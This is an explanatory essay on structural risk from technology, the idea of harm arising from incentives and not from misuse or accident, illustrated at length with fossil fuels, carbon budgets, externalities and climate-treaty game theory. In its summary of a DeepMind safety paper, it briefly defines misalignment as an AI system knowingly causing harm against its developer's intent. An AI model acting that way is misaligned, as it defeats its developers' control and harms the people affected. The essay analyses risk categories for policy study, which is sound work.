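# Structural Risk from Technology: How Harm Arises Without Malice or Incompetence, and What Fossil Fuels Show

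## What is a structural risk, and how does it differ from misuse and accident?

Structural risk, a term from AI policy, is the danger that a technology causes harm even though nobody intends harm and the technology works as designed. The harm comes from the situation in which people make their choices: what they gain by using the technology, what they lose by holding back while others go ahead, and who bears the damage. The usual example is fossil fuels. For two centuries people have burned coal, oil and gas to heat homes, move goods and run factories. The fuels served those purposes, but burning them also changed the climate.

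Researchers adopted a new term because the two they already had did not fit such cases. *Misuse* is harm caused by someone deliberately using a technology for a harmful end, such as making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic video) of a politician to disrupt an election. An *accident* is harm caused by a technology behaving in a way its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits another vehicle. Such accidents are older than AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which crashed because of one missing hyphen. People who worry about misuse tend to propose limits on who may publish or obtain dangerous capabilities, while people who worry about accidents try to build systems that have workings engineers can inspect and that do not fail badly in unfamiliar conditions.

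### The 2019 argument

Dividing risks into misuse and accident had become the prevailing approach in the field when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called it incomplete in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that both categories draw attention only to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system malfunctions. Policy then focuses on that step too, so governments write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous devices and punish the culprit. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and somebody could usually have intervened earlier.

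One example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the railways ran on interlocking schedules, a government had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all, and could not call up some troops slowly while it waited to see what its neighbours did. On a prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen a war that many people attribute largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty. On this account, the railways contributed to the war even though nobody misused them and they did not malfunction.

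Zwetsloot and Dafoe warn that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered, and they conclude only that a technology *could* have far-reaching bad effects in this way. Their caution is appropriate, because a disputed case can illustrate how the mechanism would work but can't show that it has ever done great damage. This may be partly why later writers prefer the example of fossil fuels.

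The example reflects a contrast that social scientists draw between agency and structure. People who think in terms of misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or keep the technology out of that person's hands, while people who think in terms of accidents ask how to make an engineer more patient, competent or careful. Both assume that better behaviour by a single agent would have cut the risk substantially. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche. One can ask which skier set it off, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep, since on a steep enough slope somebody or something else would have done it.

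So they want people to ask questions about a new technology that don't assume anyone is at fault: whether it will make defensive moves look like offensive ones, spread easily, open a gap between private gain and public harm, or make a competition look winner-take-all.

Technology and the circumstances in which people make decisions can influence each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration of technology changing those circumstances is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines by sifting surveillance data, a state that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI was used in the war itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible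 this scenario is.

Circumstances also change how people build and use a technology. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to hand decisions to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed. An officer in that position may deploy such weapons despite knowing they are prone to accidents. Competitive pressure can also contribute to what looks like an engineering failure, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue about a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018.

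### Where the fossil-fuel example comes from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention fossil fuels in their 2019 article, and they cite climate change as an example of harm only once, in a list. They want AI policy to draw on social scientists and historians, who study how bad outcomes "from climate change to segregation to war" come about without anyone necessarily intending them.

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke (a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI) and Jess Whittlestone state explicitly that a technology can do harm even when it works properly and nobody sets out to misuse it. They give the effect of fossil fuels on climate change as an example in brackets. They don't argue for the example, presumably because they expected no reader to dispute it.

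Later accounts have expanded the example. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, traces fossil fuels from the first coal-fired power plants and railways, through the combustion engine, to the transport of military equipment to the fronts of the Second World War. His list of side effects includes rising carbon dioxide, ill health from pollution and factory work, the rapid growth of cities and a larger arms industry. Justin, another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, calls petroleum a classic example of structural risk and says its effects include sea-level rise, microplastics, urban air pollution and belligerent petrostates.

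The longer versions of these lists illustrate structural risk less well. A belligerent petrostate is a poor example of harm without ill will, because its government is hostile. The bracketed version from 2022 is a narrower and better example, in which people burn a fuel, the fuel burns properly, and the climate warms. Readers can check its two claims, that the technology worked as intended and that nobody deliberately misused it, though the second is a historical claim and much more contestable.

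In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal. Because he assumed the problem would be scarcity, he did not ask what would happen if the coal lasted and people kept burning it. Justin suspects that a preoccupation with misuse and with AI systems that turn against their developers could be a similar mistake, in which people fear the first obvious problem and don't examine what lies beyond it. One missed prediction is thin evidence for that, and Justin admits to being wary of drawing strong conclusions from past failures of foresight. But the parallel does explain why the fossil-fuel case appeals to people who think the field is focused on the wrong risks.

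### A way of looking, or a class of risks?

Clarke and Whittlestone wrote their post because people were using "structural risk" to mean different things, and they had become confused about its boundaries themselves. They treat structure primarily as a perspective, one that asks how much structural factors contribute to a given risk. They use "structural factors" to mean incentives that make even competent, well-meaning actors more likely to act in ways that result in harm.

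Any risk can be examined for structural causes, including misuse and accidents. Suppose researchers publish a language model because publication brings them reputation, and a propagandist then uses it to produce misinformation in bulk. The propagandist is guilty of misuse, but the incentive to publish is a structural factor in the same event. Similarly, if a company skimps on safety mechanisms because its rivals do, and its system fails, the failure is an accident with a structural cause.

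If that is right, it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk from AI is structural. If analysts listed ten ways AI might cause a catastrophe, they might find commercial or military pressure at work in nine of them, a malicious person in four and a malfunction in six. They could then call 90% of the risks structural, 40% misuse and 60% accidents, which adds up to 190%. These figures would be of very little help to someone deciding where to spend money. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing the actors' incentives could reduce it compared with doing something else.

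Many writers nevertheless treat structural risk as a third class, and the subtitle of the 2019 article, "Accidents, Misuse and Structure", encourages this. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. Kilian calls structural risk a distinct category and divides it into three: social pressures that lead to a hazard from AI, AI systems that lead to a wider social harm, and feedback loops between the two. He also reports that some researchers, including Clarke, think most AI risks are inherently structural. This is an odd use of Clarke and Whittlestone's post, since they argue that once every risk can have structural causes, the proportion of risks that are structural is no longer meaningful.

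Still, there is a reason to treat structural risk as a separate category, because some risks would remain even without malice or incompetence. Clarke and Whittlestone give examples. Competent firms and governments with no ill intent might hand more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive. Privacy might erode because AI makes surveillance more profitable. Incentives explain most of the risk in cases like these, so it is convenient to have a name for them. Clarke and Whittlestone accept using "structural risk" as a category, provided that whoever does so says so and accepts that its boundaries are vague.

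Clarke later became more sceptical. In a comment under the post, he replied to a reader who disliked the distinction between accident and misuse. He wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that sorting risks by which of these is "mostly" to blame seemed unnecessary and confusing. He is probably right when the aim is to decide what to do about a particular danger. The category of structural risk does little harm unless people try to measure how big it is.

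### Two later schemes

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches very skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk. Misuse keeps roughly its old meaning, but they split what used to be "accident" into misalignment, where an AI system knowingly (in a very broad sense) causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing. Structural risks are harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems and that nobody could have prevented just by changing "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". This definition incorporates the 2019 assumption about single agents.

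The paper later adds two more conditions for a structural risk: no human or AI intends the harm, and its cause stretches over so long a period that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. The condition about time fits climate change very well. It fits the 2019 nuclear scenario badly, because the danger there is that a frightened government in a crisis feels it cannot wait. The scenario fits better if we count from years earlier, when states build the surveillance systems, but then the condition excludes very little.

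Shah and colleagues stress that their four areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything. They group risks by the kind of countermeasure that would help, which is why the paper leaves out structural risks. Each structural risk tends to call for its own approach, so a single technical fix for all or most of them is unlikely. Many need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create, and deciding what counts as a solution may require political debate. Shah and colleagues still expect some of their technical work to help indirectly, because regulators can only get models to follow a rule if developers know how to make them follow it.

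These are fair reasons for a paper about engineering, but every other developer could give them just as truthfully. If each company reasonably leaves the shared problem to somebody else, nobody in the industry works on it. Shah and colleagues see part of this. They warn that competition could set off a race to the bottom on safety, and they hope their paper will help build common standards.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts helped to prepare it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and the report examines two of them, disruption of labour markets and loss of human autonomy. In one clinical study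 cited in the report, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours on their own after several months of working with AI support. This is a single study in a young field, but it fits the pattern of structural risk because the clinicians were using the tool for its proper purpose.

"Systemic" does not mean quite the same thing as "structural", however. It describes how widely people use a technology, not why they use it or whether one of them could safely stop. Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure on developers to put speed before caution, but they treat it as an obstacle to managing risk, not as a systemic risk. The term also has a separate meaning in the EU's AI Act, where it covers risks from general-purpose models that could do harm on a large scale. A model that helped a terrorist build a weapon might therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act and a risk of malicious use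 in the international report.

From here on, a *structural risk* is a risk that comes mainly from the incentives and circumstances that shape many actors' decisions, rather than from one actor's ill will or one system's failure. A *structural factor* is an incentive or circumstance that makes even competent, well-meaning actors more likely to act in ways that end in harm. Clarke and Whittlestone speak only of incentives. These definitions add circumstances to cover things like a railway timetable, which rewards nobody but limits what a government can do. The word "mainly" leaves the boundary vague, as Clarke and Whittlestone accepted it must. A structural risk can therefore involve some malice and some blunders, provided that no single person, firm, state or system could have averted the harm by behaving differently.

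## How does fuel that burns exactly as intended change the climate?

Fossil fuels warm the climate even when they burn properly, because complete combustion produces carbon dioxide (CO2). Coal, oil and gas consist mostly of carbon and hydrogen. When they burn completely, each carbon atom joins two oxygen atoms from the air to form CO2. For natural gas, which is mostly methane, the reaction is CH4 + 2 O2 → CO2 + 2 H2O. A badly adjusted engine also gives off soot and carbon monoxide, because some of the carbon did not get enough oxygen. Engineers can eliminate those by tuning the engine, but not the CO2, because the reaction that produces it also releases the heat.

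Winds then carry the gas around the world within a year or two. So a tonne emitted in Ohio has the same effect on global temperature as a tonne emitted in Shanxi, and the warming is not concentrated near the source.

Sunlight passes through CO2 almost unhindered and warms the land and sea, which give off infrared radiation. CO2 absorbs part of that radiation and sends some of it back down. The Earth therefore loses less heat than it receives until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimates in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* that the ocean has absorbed 91% of the extra heat and the atmosphere about 1%.

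Cleaner burning can expose warming that pollution had masked. Coal and oil contain sulphur, which forms particles that reflect sunlight and cool the planet a little. Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC), a project that updates the IPCC's main figures every year, reports in its *Summary of Key Findings* (2026) that sulphur emissions have fallen and that this is unmasking part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Removing the sulphur was still right because the particles severely damage health. But sulphur is an impurity in the fuel, and removing it did not reduce the carbon dioxide that is the main product of burning.

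### Why the total matters more than the rate

Plants, soils and seawater take up about half of the CO2 that people emit. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts the share at 49% over the past decade, with 22% going into the land and 27% into the ocean. Researchers disagree about whether this share has stayed constant. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) described it as nearly constant over six decades, at about 56%. *Multi-source land-use emissions reveal rising airborne fraction* (2026) instead finds that the share left in the air rose from about 40% to about 47% between 1959 and 2024. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows precisely how much CO2 comes from clearing forests and other changes in land use.

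Some of the CO2 from burning fossil fuels stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years. In *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*, Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009) compared carbon cycle models and found that 20–35% of the CO2 remains in the atmosphere after the ocean has absorbed what it can, which takes between 2 and 20 centuries. Seawater absorbs CO2 through a reaction that uses up carbonate, so the more it has absorbed, the less it can still take in. Reactions with calcium carbonate remove more CO2 over the next few thousand years, and the weathering of rock removes the rest over hundreds of thousands of years.

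Many people think CO2 lasts about a century in the air, and Archer and colleagues trace this to a confusion between two meanings of "lifetime". A single molecule may leave the air within years by changing places with one from the sea or a leaf, but this exchange doesn't change the amount in the air. The effect on the climate depends on how long the excess lasts. The IPCC's 1990 summary gave a lifetime of 50 to 200 years, which was the time the gas takes to reach a balance with the ocean, and later IPCC reports lowered the bottom of that range to five years.

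Because CO2 lasts so long, each year's emissions add to those of earlier years. As the ocean absorbs more CO2, a larger part of each new tonne stays in the air. But each tonne added to the air traps less heat than the one before, because the CO2 already there absorbs much of the same radiation. Archer and colleagues cite work showing that these two effects largely cancel, so a kilogram of CO2 causes nearly the same amount of heating whether people emit it early or late in the fossil-fuel era.

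The result is close to a straight line:

warming ≈ 0.45°C × (total CO2 emitted ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes)

Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. They put total emissions from 1850 to 2019 at 2,390 billion tonnes, give or take 240 billion. Multiplying those emissions by the best estimate gives 1.08°C of warming, close to their separate best estimate of 1.07°C for human-caused warming by 2010–2019. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the calculation leaves out both the warming from methane and other gases and the roughly equal cooling from particles that reflect sunlight.

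*Cumulative emissions*, meaning all the CO2 emitted so far, therefore largely determine how much the planet has warmed. A country or a company that emits less each year is still adding to the total. If emissions stopped, the temperature would probably stay within a few tenths of a degree of where it was. To halt the warming at any level, the world has to reach net zero, the point at which people remove as much CO2 as they emit.

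### Emissions and the remaining budget in 2026

In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published that November, the Global Carbon Project, an international research group that tracks emissions, projected 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 for the year, 0.4% less than in 2025. Oil accounts for most of the fall, probably because of the energy shock from the Iran conflict. The uncertainty range runs from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so the decrease is not certain. Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use add 5.1 billion tonnes, which brings the total to 43.3 billion, up from 42.8 billion in 2025.

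The concentration of CO2 in the air is set to reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level. CSIRO expects it to grow by 2.2 parts per million over the year, even though fossil emissions are falling slightly. The concentration keeps rising because emissions still add CO2 to the air faster than natural processes remove it.

The straight line also lets scientists calculate a *remaining carbon budget*, the amount of CO2 people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. The Global Carbon Project estimates a budget of 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the limit governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to aim for. That is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. The budget is 510 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion tonnes, or about 24 years of emissions, for 2°C.

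These budgets are less exact than they look. IGCC estimates 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2026. The Global Carbon Project's estimate fell from 170 billion to 150 billion tonnes in a year when the world emitted more than 40 billion, so part of the change must come from revised estimates. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, an error of 0.1°C in the warming so far corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, which is more than the entire budget. The difference between 130 and 150 billion is therefore too small to plan around, and both figures mean that the 1.5°C budget is nearly gone.

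### One coal plant

Global Energy Monitor, which keeps records of the world's power plants, works through the example of a one-gigawatt coal plant in *Estimating carbon dioxide emissions from coal plants*. The plant runs at 80% of its capacity, so it generates about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Each kilowatt-hour takes 8,863 Btu of heat from coal (a Btu is about 1,055 joules), so the plant needs some 65,500 terajoules a year. Sub-bituminous coal, a common type, gives off 96,100 kilograms of CO2 per terajoule, so the plant emits 6.3 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

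This estimate is close to what real plants emit. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation* that American coal plants emitted 709 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023 while generating 675 billion kilowatt-hours. At that rate, the example plant would emit a little over 7 million tonnes.

Making coal plants more efficient would reduce their emissions but not eliminate them. A plant that turned all the energy in its coal into electricity would need 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour. Global Energy Monitor notes that no such plant can exist, but if one did, it would still emit 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for the same output.

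In its *Global Coal Plant Tracker methodology*, GEM assumes that a plant operates for 40 years, which gives lifetime emissions of 252 million tonnes. The table below applies the IPCC's formula to these amounts and includes the world's emissions for comparison.

| Source of emissions | CO2 | Warming, best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant, one year | 6.3 million tonnes | 0.000003°C | 0.000002 to 0.000004°C |
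| The plant, 40 years | 252 million tonnes | 0.00011°C | 0.00007 to 0.00016°C |
| The world, 2026 | 43.3 billion tonnes | 0.019°C | 0.012 to 0.027°C |
| The world, 1850–2019 | 2,390 billion tonnes | 1.08°C | 0.65 to 1.51°C |

Over 40 years of operation, the plant warms the world by about 0.0001°C. This estimate is probably high, because GEM now assumes a life of 35 years and the average coal plant worldwide ran at only 55% of capacity in 2023. Using those two figures lowers the estimate to about 0.00007°C.

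No instrument could detect warming as small as the plant's lifetime contribution. Allan and colleagues' estimate of how much warmer the world was in 2011–2020 than in the late nineteenth century has a range a quarter of a degree wide, more than two thousand times that contribution. The effects of much larger changes in emissions can also go undetected. In 2020 the pandemic cut fossil emissions by 5.7%, the largest fall in the record since 1960, but Allan and colleagues report no detectable decrease in the rate at which CO2 built up in the air that year, and no climate response distinguishable from natural variation.

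The plant still adds to warming, because warming rises in a straight line with total emissions and every tonne counts from the first. The warming since 1850 is the sum of a very large number of undetectable contributions. Even one year's new construction matters. Lempriere (2026), in *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025*, reports that the world added nearly 100 gigawatts of coal power that year. If all of it ran like the example plant for 40 years, it would emit about 25 billion tonnes of CO2, a sixth of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. At the average load of 55%, it would emit about 17 billion.

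People usually learn from accidents. When a boiler explodes, investigators find the faulty valve, and the next boiler has a better one. The operator of a coal plant can't learn about its effect on the climate this way, because one plant's emissions cause no observable change. The plant's contribution to warming can only be calculated, and the operator has no commercial reason to calculate it.

### A cost that is missing from the price

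Economists call the plant's effect on the climate an *externality*: a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people who had no part in the decision and is not included in the price. The idea, though not the word, goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou started from an owner who keeps investing in a business until the last pound spent brings in only just more than a pound. If the owner bears all the costs and receives all the benefits, this is also the best point for society to stop. But if some of the cost falls on other people, the owner will invest beyond what is best for society, because each extra pound still earns the owner a profit.

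Pigou's examples came from the age of coal. Sparks from railway engines set fire to woods beside the line, and factory smoke damaged buildings and forced townspeople to spend more on washing their clothes. None of his owners needs to be unusually greedy or careless. They respond sensibly to prices, and the prices are wrong. (His remedy was to tax such activities, which is the origin of the carbon tax.)

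Calculating how wrong the price of coal power is requires the *social cost of carbon*, the monetary value of the damage done by one more tonne of CO2. Economists compute it with a chain of models. They first project population, income and emissions over the next few centuries, then use the emissions to project temperatures. A damage function converts the temperatures into losses, such as failed harvests, deaths from heat and flooded coasts. Economists run the chain again with an extra pulse of CO2 and calculate the added damage in each year. Finally, they discount future losses, giving them less weight than the same losses today, and add everything up.

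Discounting has a large effect because CO2 lasts so long. At 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today, and at 3% as about $5. Some economists take the rate from what investors earn in the market. Others think choosing the rate is a moral question about how much the welfare of people not yet born should count, and they usually want a lower rate.

In 2021 a working group of US government agencies put the damage from emitting a tonne of CO2 at $51, an interim value based on three older models and a discount rate of 3%. *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) estimated it at $185, with a range from $44 to $413, using a 2% discount rate and newer research on damage. Nearly all of the $185 comes from deaths and lost harvests. With a 3% rate the same model gives $80, so most of the difference between $51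 and $185 is due to the discount rate, and the rest to changes in the models.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimated that each ton of carbon dioxide does more than $1,000 of damage. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries' growth in locally hot and locally cool years. Bilal and Känzig reasoned that global heat brings more extreme weather than local heat does, so they studied what happens to economies when the whole planet is unusually warm. They found that one degree of warming lowers world output by 12%. Their argument for using global temperature is good, but the world has only one global temperature each year, and its effect is hard to separate from those of wars, oil shocks and other events that hit all economies at once. An estimate this large from a single study needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

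The coal plant's 6.3 million tonnes a year cause about $320 million of damage at $51 a tonne, $1.2 billion at $185 and $6.6 billion at Bilal and Känzig's figure. The middle estimate is equivalent to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than many households pay for the electricity itself.

Warming of three-millionths of a degree could cause $1.2 billion in damage because it affects so many people. Divided among everyone now alive, that is about 14 cents each, and much of the damage will fall on people not yet born. No victim loses enough from this one plant to notice the loss or sue over it.

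### What people got in return

The social cost of carbon covers only damage. A fair account must also include the benefits of burning the fuel, which were very large. The example plant supplies 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year to people who are willing to pay for them. The Maddison Project, which reconstructs historical incomes, estimates that worldwide income per person rose from about $1,100 in 1820 to about $15,000 in 2018, in 2011 prices. Life expectancy at birth was about 32 years in 1900 and is about 73 now.

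Fossil fuels deserve only part of the credit for this. Vaccines, clean water and antibiotics saved a great many of those lives, and smoke from coal shortened others. But it takes energy to pump and treat water and to run hospitals. Fossil fuels helped most clearly through food, because factories make nitrogen fertiliser mostly from natural gas and coal. Erisman, Sutton and colleagues estimated in *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (2008) that this fertiliser feeds nearly half of humanity.

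These benefits explain why people kept burning fossil fuels without anyone needing to wish harm. But they do not cancel the externality, because the person who switches on the light pays for the electricity and benefits at once, while the damage occurs over centuries and mostly affects other people. The large benefits of two centuries of fossil fuels also do not show that the next coal plant is worth building, because that depends on what else could supply the electricity.

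A mill owner who gave up coal in 1850 would have gone back to water, wood and muscle, but a utility today can switch to solar or wind power. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in world energy demand in 2026. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while they grew, up from 22 in the previous decade. Those 40 produce 26% of the world's fossil CO2.

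## Why does one actor's restraint change so little?

A utility that swaps coal for wind pays for the turbines itself, while the benefit to the climate is shared by eight billion people. Every other utility is in the same position, and so is every government that considers making its utilities switch. Economists call this a *collective action problem*: each actor does best by carrying on as before, although all would be better off if everyone held back.

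### A game with 100 countries

In a hypothetical world of 100 identical countries, each can either cut its emissions by one unit or carry on as before. A cut costs the country that makes it $9.5 billion and saves every country, including that one, $1 billion in damage.

A country that cuts alone pays 9.5 and gets 1 back, so it loses 8.5. If all 100 countries cut, each pays 9.5 and gets 100 back, so it gains 90.5. Every government would prefer that to nobody cutting.

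But suppose 99 countries have already cut and the last one is deciding. If it cuts too, it ends up with 90.5. If it doesn't, it keeps the 99 it gets from the others' cuts and pays nothing. Cutting again leaves it 8.5 worse off, and this is true however many others cut. So 100 sensible governments all decline, and each ends up with nothing when it could have had 90.5. This can happen without any of them being malicious or confused about the climate.

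Any game of this kind has the same result if a cut costs the country making it more than that country gains, but less than all the countries gain together. In this example, that means any cost between 1 and 100.

### What a treaty can secure

The obvious remedy is a treaty, but nobody can force a sovereign state to join or stay. The economist Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treated this as the essential feature of environmental treaties and asked which ones countries would keep out of self-interest. Such a treaty must be internally stable, meaning that no member can do better by leaving, and externally stable, meaning that no outsider can do better by joining (*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, 2026).

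Barrett later used a simple three-stage game, summarised in lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021). Countries first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to cut, and finally each outsider decides for itself. Solving the game means working backwards from the last stage.

Outsiders don't cut, because they would pay 9.5 to get 1. Members, however, take account of what their cuts are worth to each other. In a treaty with nine members, each cut brings the group 9 and costs it 9.5, so the members don't cut. With ten members, each cut brings the group 10, so they do. Knowing this, countries can work out whether to join:

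| Members | Do they cut? | Each member's gain | Its gain if it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 | Yes | 1.5 | 10 |
| 100 | Yes | 90.5 | 99 |

Ten is the only size at which a treaty that cuts emissions will hold. A member that left would end the treaty and lose its 0.5. An outsider already receives 10 without cutting its own emissions and would have only 1.5 if it joined. A treaty with eleven members won't hold because any of them can leave and rely on the other ten to keep cutting emissions.

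The ten members gain 0.5 each, or 5 in all, and the 90 outsiders gain 10 each, or 900 in all. The treaty's total gain is therefore 905, a tenth of the 9,050 that the world would gain if every country cut. Nearly all of the 905 goes to countries that made no cuts.

In this game, a treaty captures most of the possible gain only when that gain is small. When a cut costs 95.5, the treaty needs 96 members and gets them, but a cut by every country would leave each only 4.5 better off. When a cut costs 1.5, a cut by every country would leave each 98.5 better off, but the stable treaty has only two members. If the cost falls below 1, countries cut without any treaty.

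### How much depends on the assumptions

The game assumes that countries are identical, that each cut is all or nothing, and that countries play once. It also leaves out payments between countries and penalties such as border taxes.

Some of these assumptions make the result too optimistic. In practice, the first cuts are cheap and later ones cost more. If a member leaves a treaty under those conditions, the others cut somewhat less instead of stopping, so the member loses less by leaving. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, find that without payments, a treaty in their model has at most three members.

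In the same model, treaties grow to include half of all countries if members can pay non-members. If non-members can pay too, every country can end up taking part. But the payments are voluntary, and a government that struggles to pay for its own cuts may find it hard to persuade voters to pay for a competitor's.

Differences between countries help less. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* cites work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) in which large treaties hold only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good.

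Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can punish one that abandons a treaty by ceasing to cut their own emissions. Barrett modelled this too, but allowed only punishments that the punishing countries would not prefer to call off. That condition is hard to meet because countries that stop cutting emissions also harm themselves. He again concluded that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. Other theorists have since found rules that can sustain full cooperation, for instance by making a country that falls short in one round do more in the next.

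The theory gives good reason to doubt that a large climate treaty can be effective without payments or penalties, though it does not prove that a large and effective treaty is impossible. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, but this is weak evidence against the theory because each country chooses its own target, so a government can join without promising more than it would have done anyway.

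### When others undo the restraint

In a fuel market, one country's restraint achieves even less than in the game, where the others don't react when one cuts back. If one country burns less oil, the price falls and others burn more, an effect economists call *leakage*.

Suppose a country gives up 100 barrels of oil. For every dollar the price falls, buyers elsewhere take one more barrel and producers pump three fewer. The price drops by $25, at which point others are burning 25 of the barrels and the other 75 stay in the ground. In general:

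leakage = D ÷ (D + S)

For each dollar the price falls, other buyers take D more barrels and producers pump S fewer. If producers pumped the same amount at any price, S would be zero and other buyers would take every barrel saved.

If a producer instead holds back 100 barrels in the same market, the price rises by $25, buyers take 25 fewer barrels, and rival producers pump 75 more, so others undo three-quarters of the restraint. Whatever makes saving oil less effective makes leaving it in the ground more effective. Someone who argues that using less oil is pointless because others will burn it must therefore accept that a producer's restraint works rather well.

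*Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) collects 310 estimates of leakage from 25 modelling studies. Without border measures, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. At that mean, a group of countries that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes reduces world emissions by 86 tonnes. These figures include both production moving abroad and the effect on fuel prices.

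These estimates come from simulations, because real leakage is hard to observe. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence in trade data that Europe's carbon market had caused leakage. But European firms received many of their permits free, so a stricter policy might have had a different result. I don't think either study supports the common claim that unilateral cuts are futile, since most of the reduction remains.

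People use less oil when its price rises. Oil became more expensive in 2026, and the Global Carbon Project projects a 1.9% fall in emissions from oil. Leakage is the reverse response, in which one actor's restraint lowers the price and others use more.

Firms face a harsher version of the problem because their rivals can take their customers. A steelmaker that uses coal emits about two tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. If it could avoid these emissions for $100 per tonne of CO2, its steel would cost about $200 more per tonne than its rivals' steel. Unless customers will pay extra for the same product, they will buy from the rivals, who will emit the CO2 that the first firm avoided.

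A government can solve this within its borders by imposing the same rule on every steelmaker. But as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, no legitimate authority governs states the way legislatures, regulators and courts govern firms.

### Groups that do restrain themselves

The biologist Garrett Hardin made this reasoning famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns him but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, which all the herdsmen share. He therefore adds another, the other herdsmen do the same, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail, since people without a conscience would profit from others' restraint. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and laws.

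In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described real communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels for centuries, often without private owners or orders from the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 let a villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed over the winter. Neighbours could enforce it by counting cows. Hardin's pasture has no rules, and he later accepted that he should have called it an *unmanaged* commons.

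Ostrom also studied failures, including some Turkish fisheries, and compared them with the successes. In the groups that lasted, people knew who had the right to use the resource and where its boundaries lay. The rules suited local conditions, and most people bound by them could help change them. Monitors answered to the users. Offenders faced mild penalties at first and stiffer ones if they persisted, and members had a cheap way to settle disputes. Governments let the groups run their own affairs. Where the resource was part of a larger system, small groups belonged to larger ones.

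The atmosphere meets few of these conditions. Nobody can shut a country out of it, and no court can fine a country for putting too much CO2 into it. It comes closest on monitoring, because governments keep reasonably good records of the fuel their economies burn. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list similar requirements for international norms on AI: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish violators. On climate, governments mostly lack the political means to punish violators.

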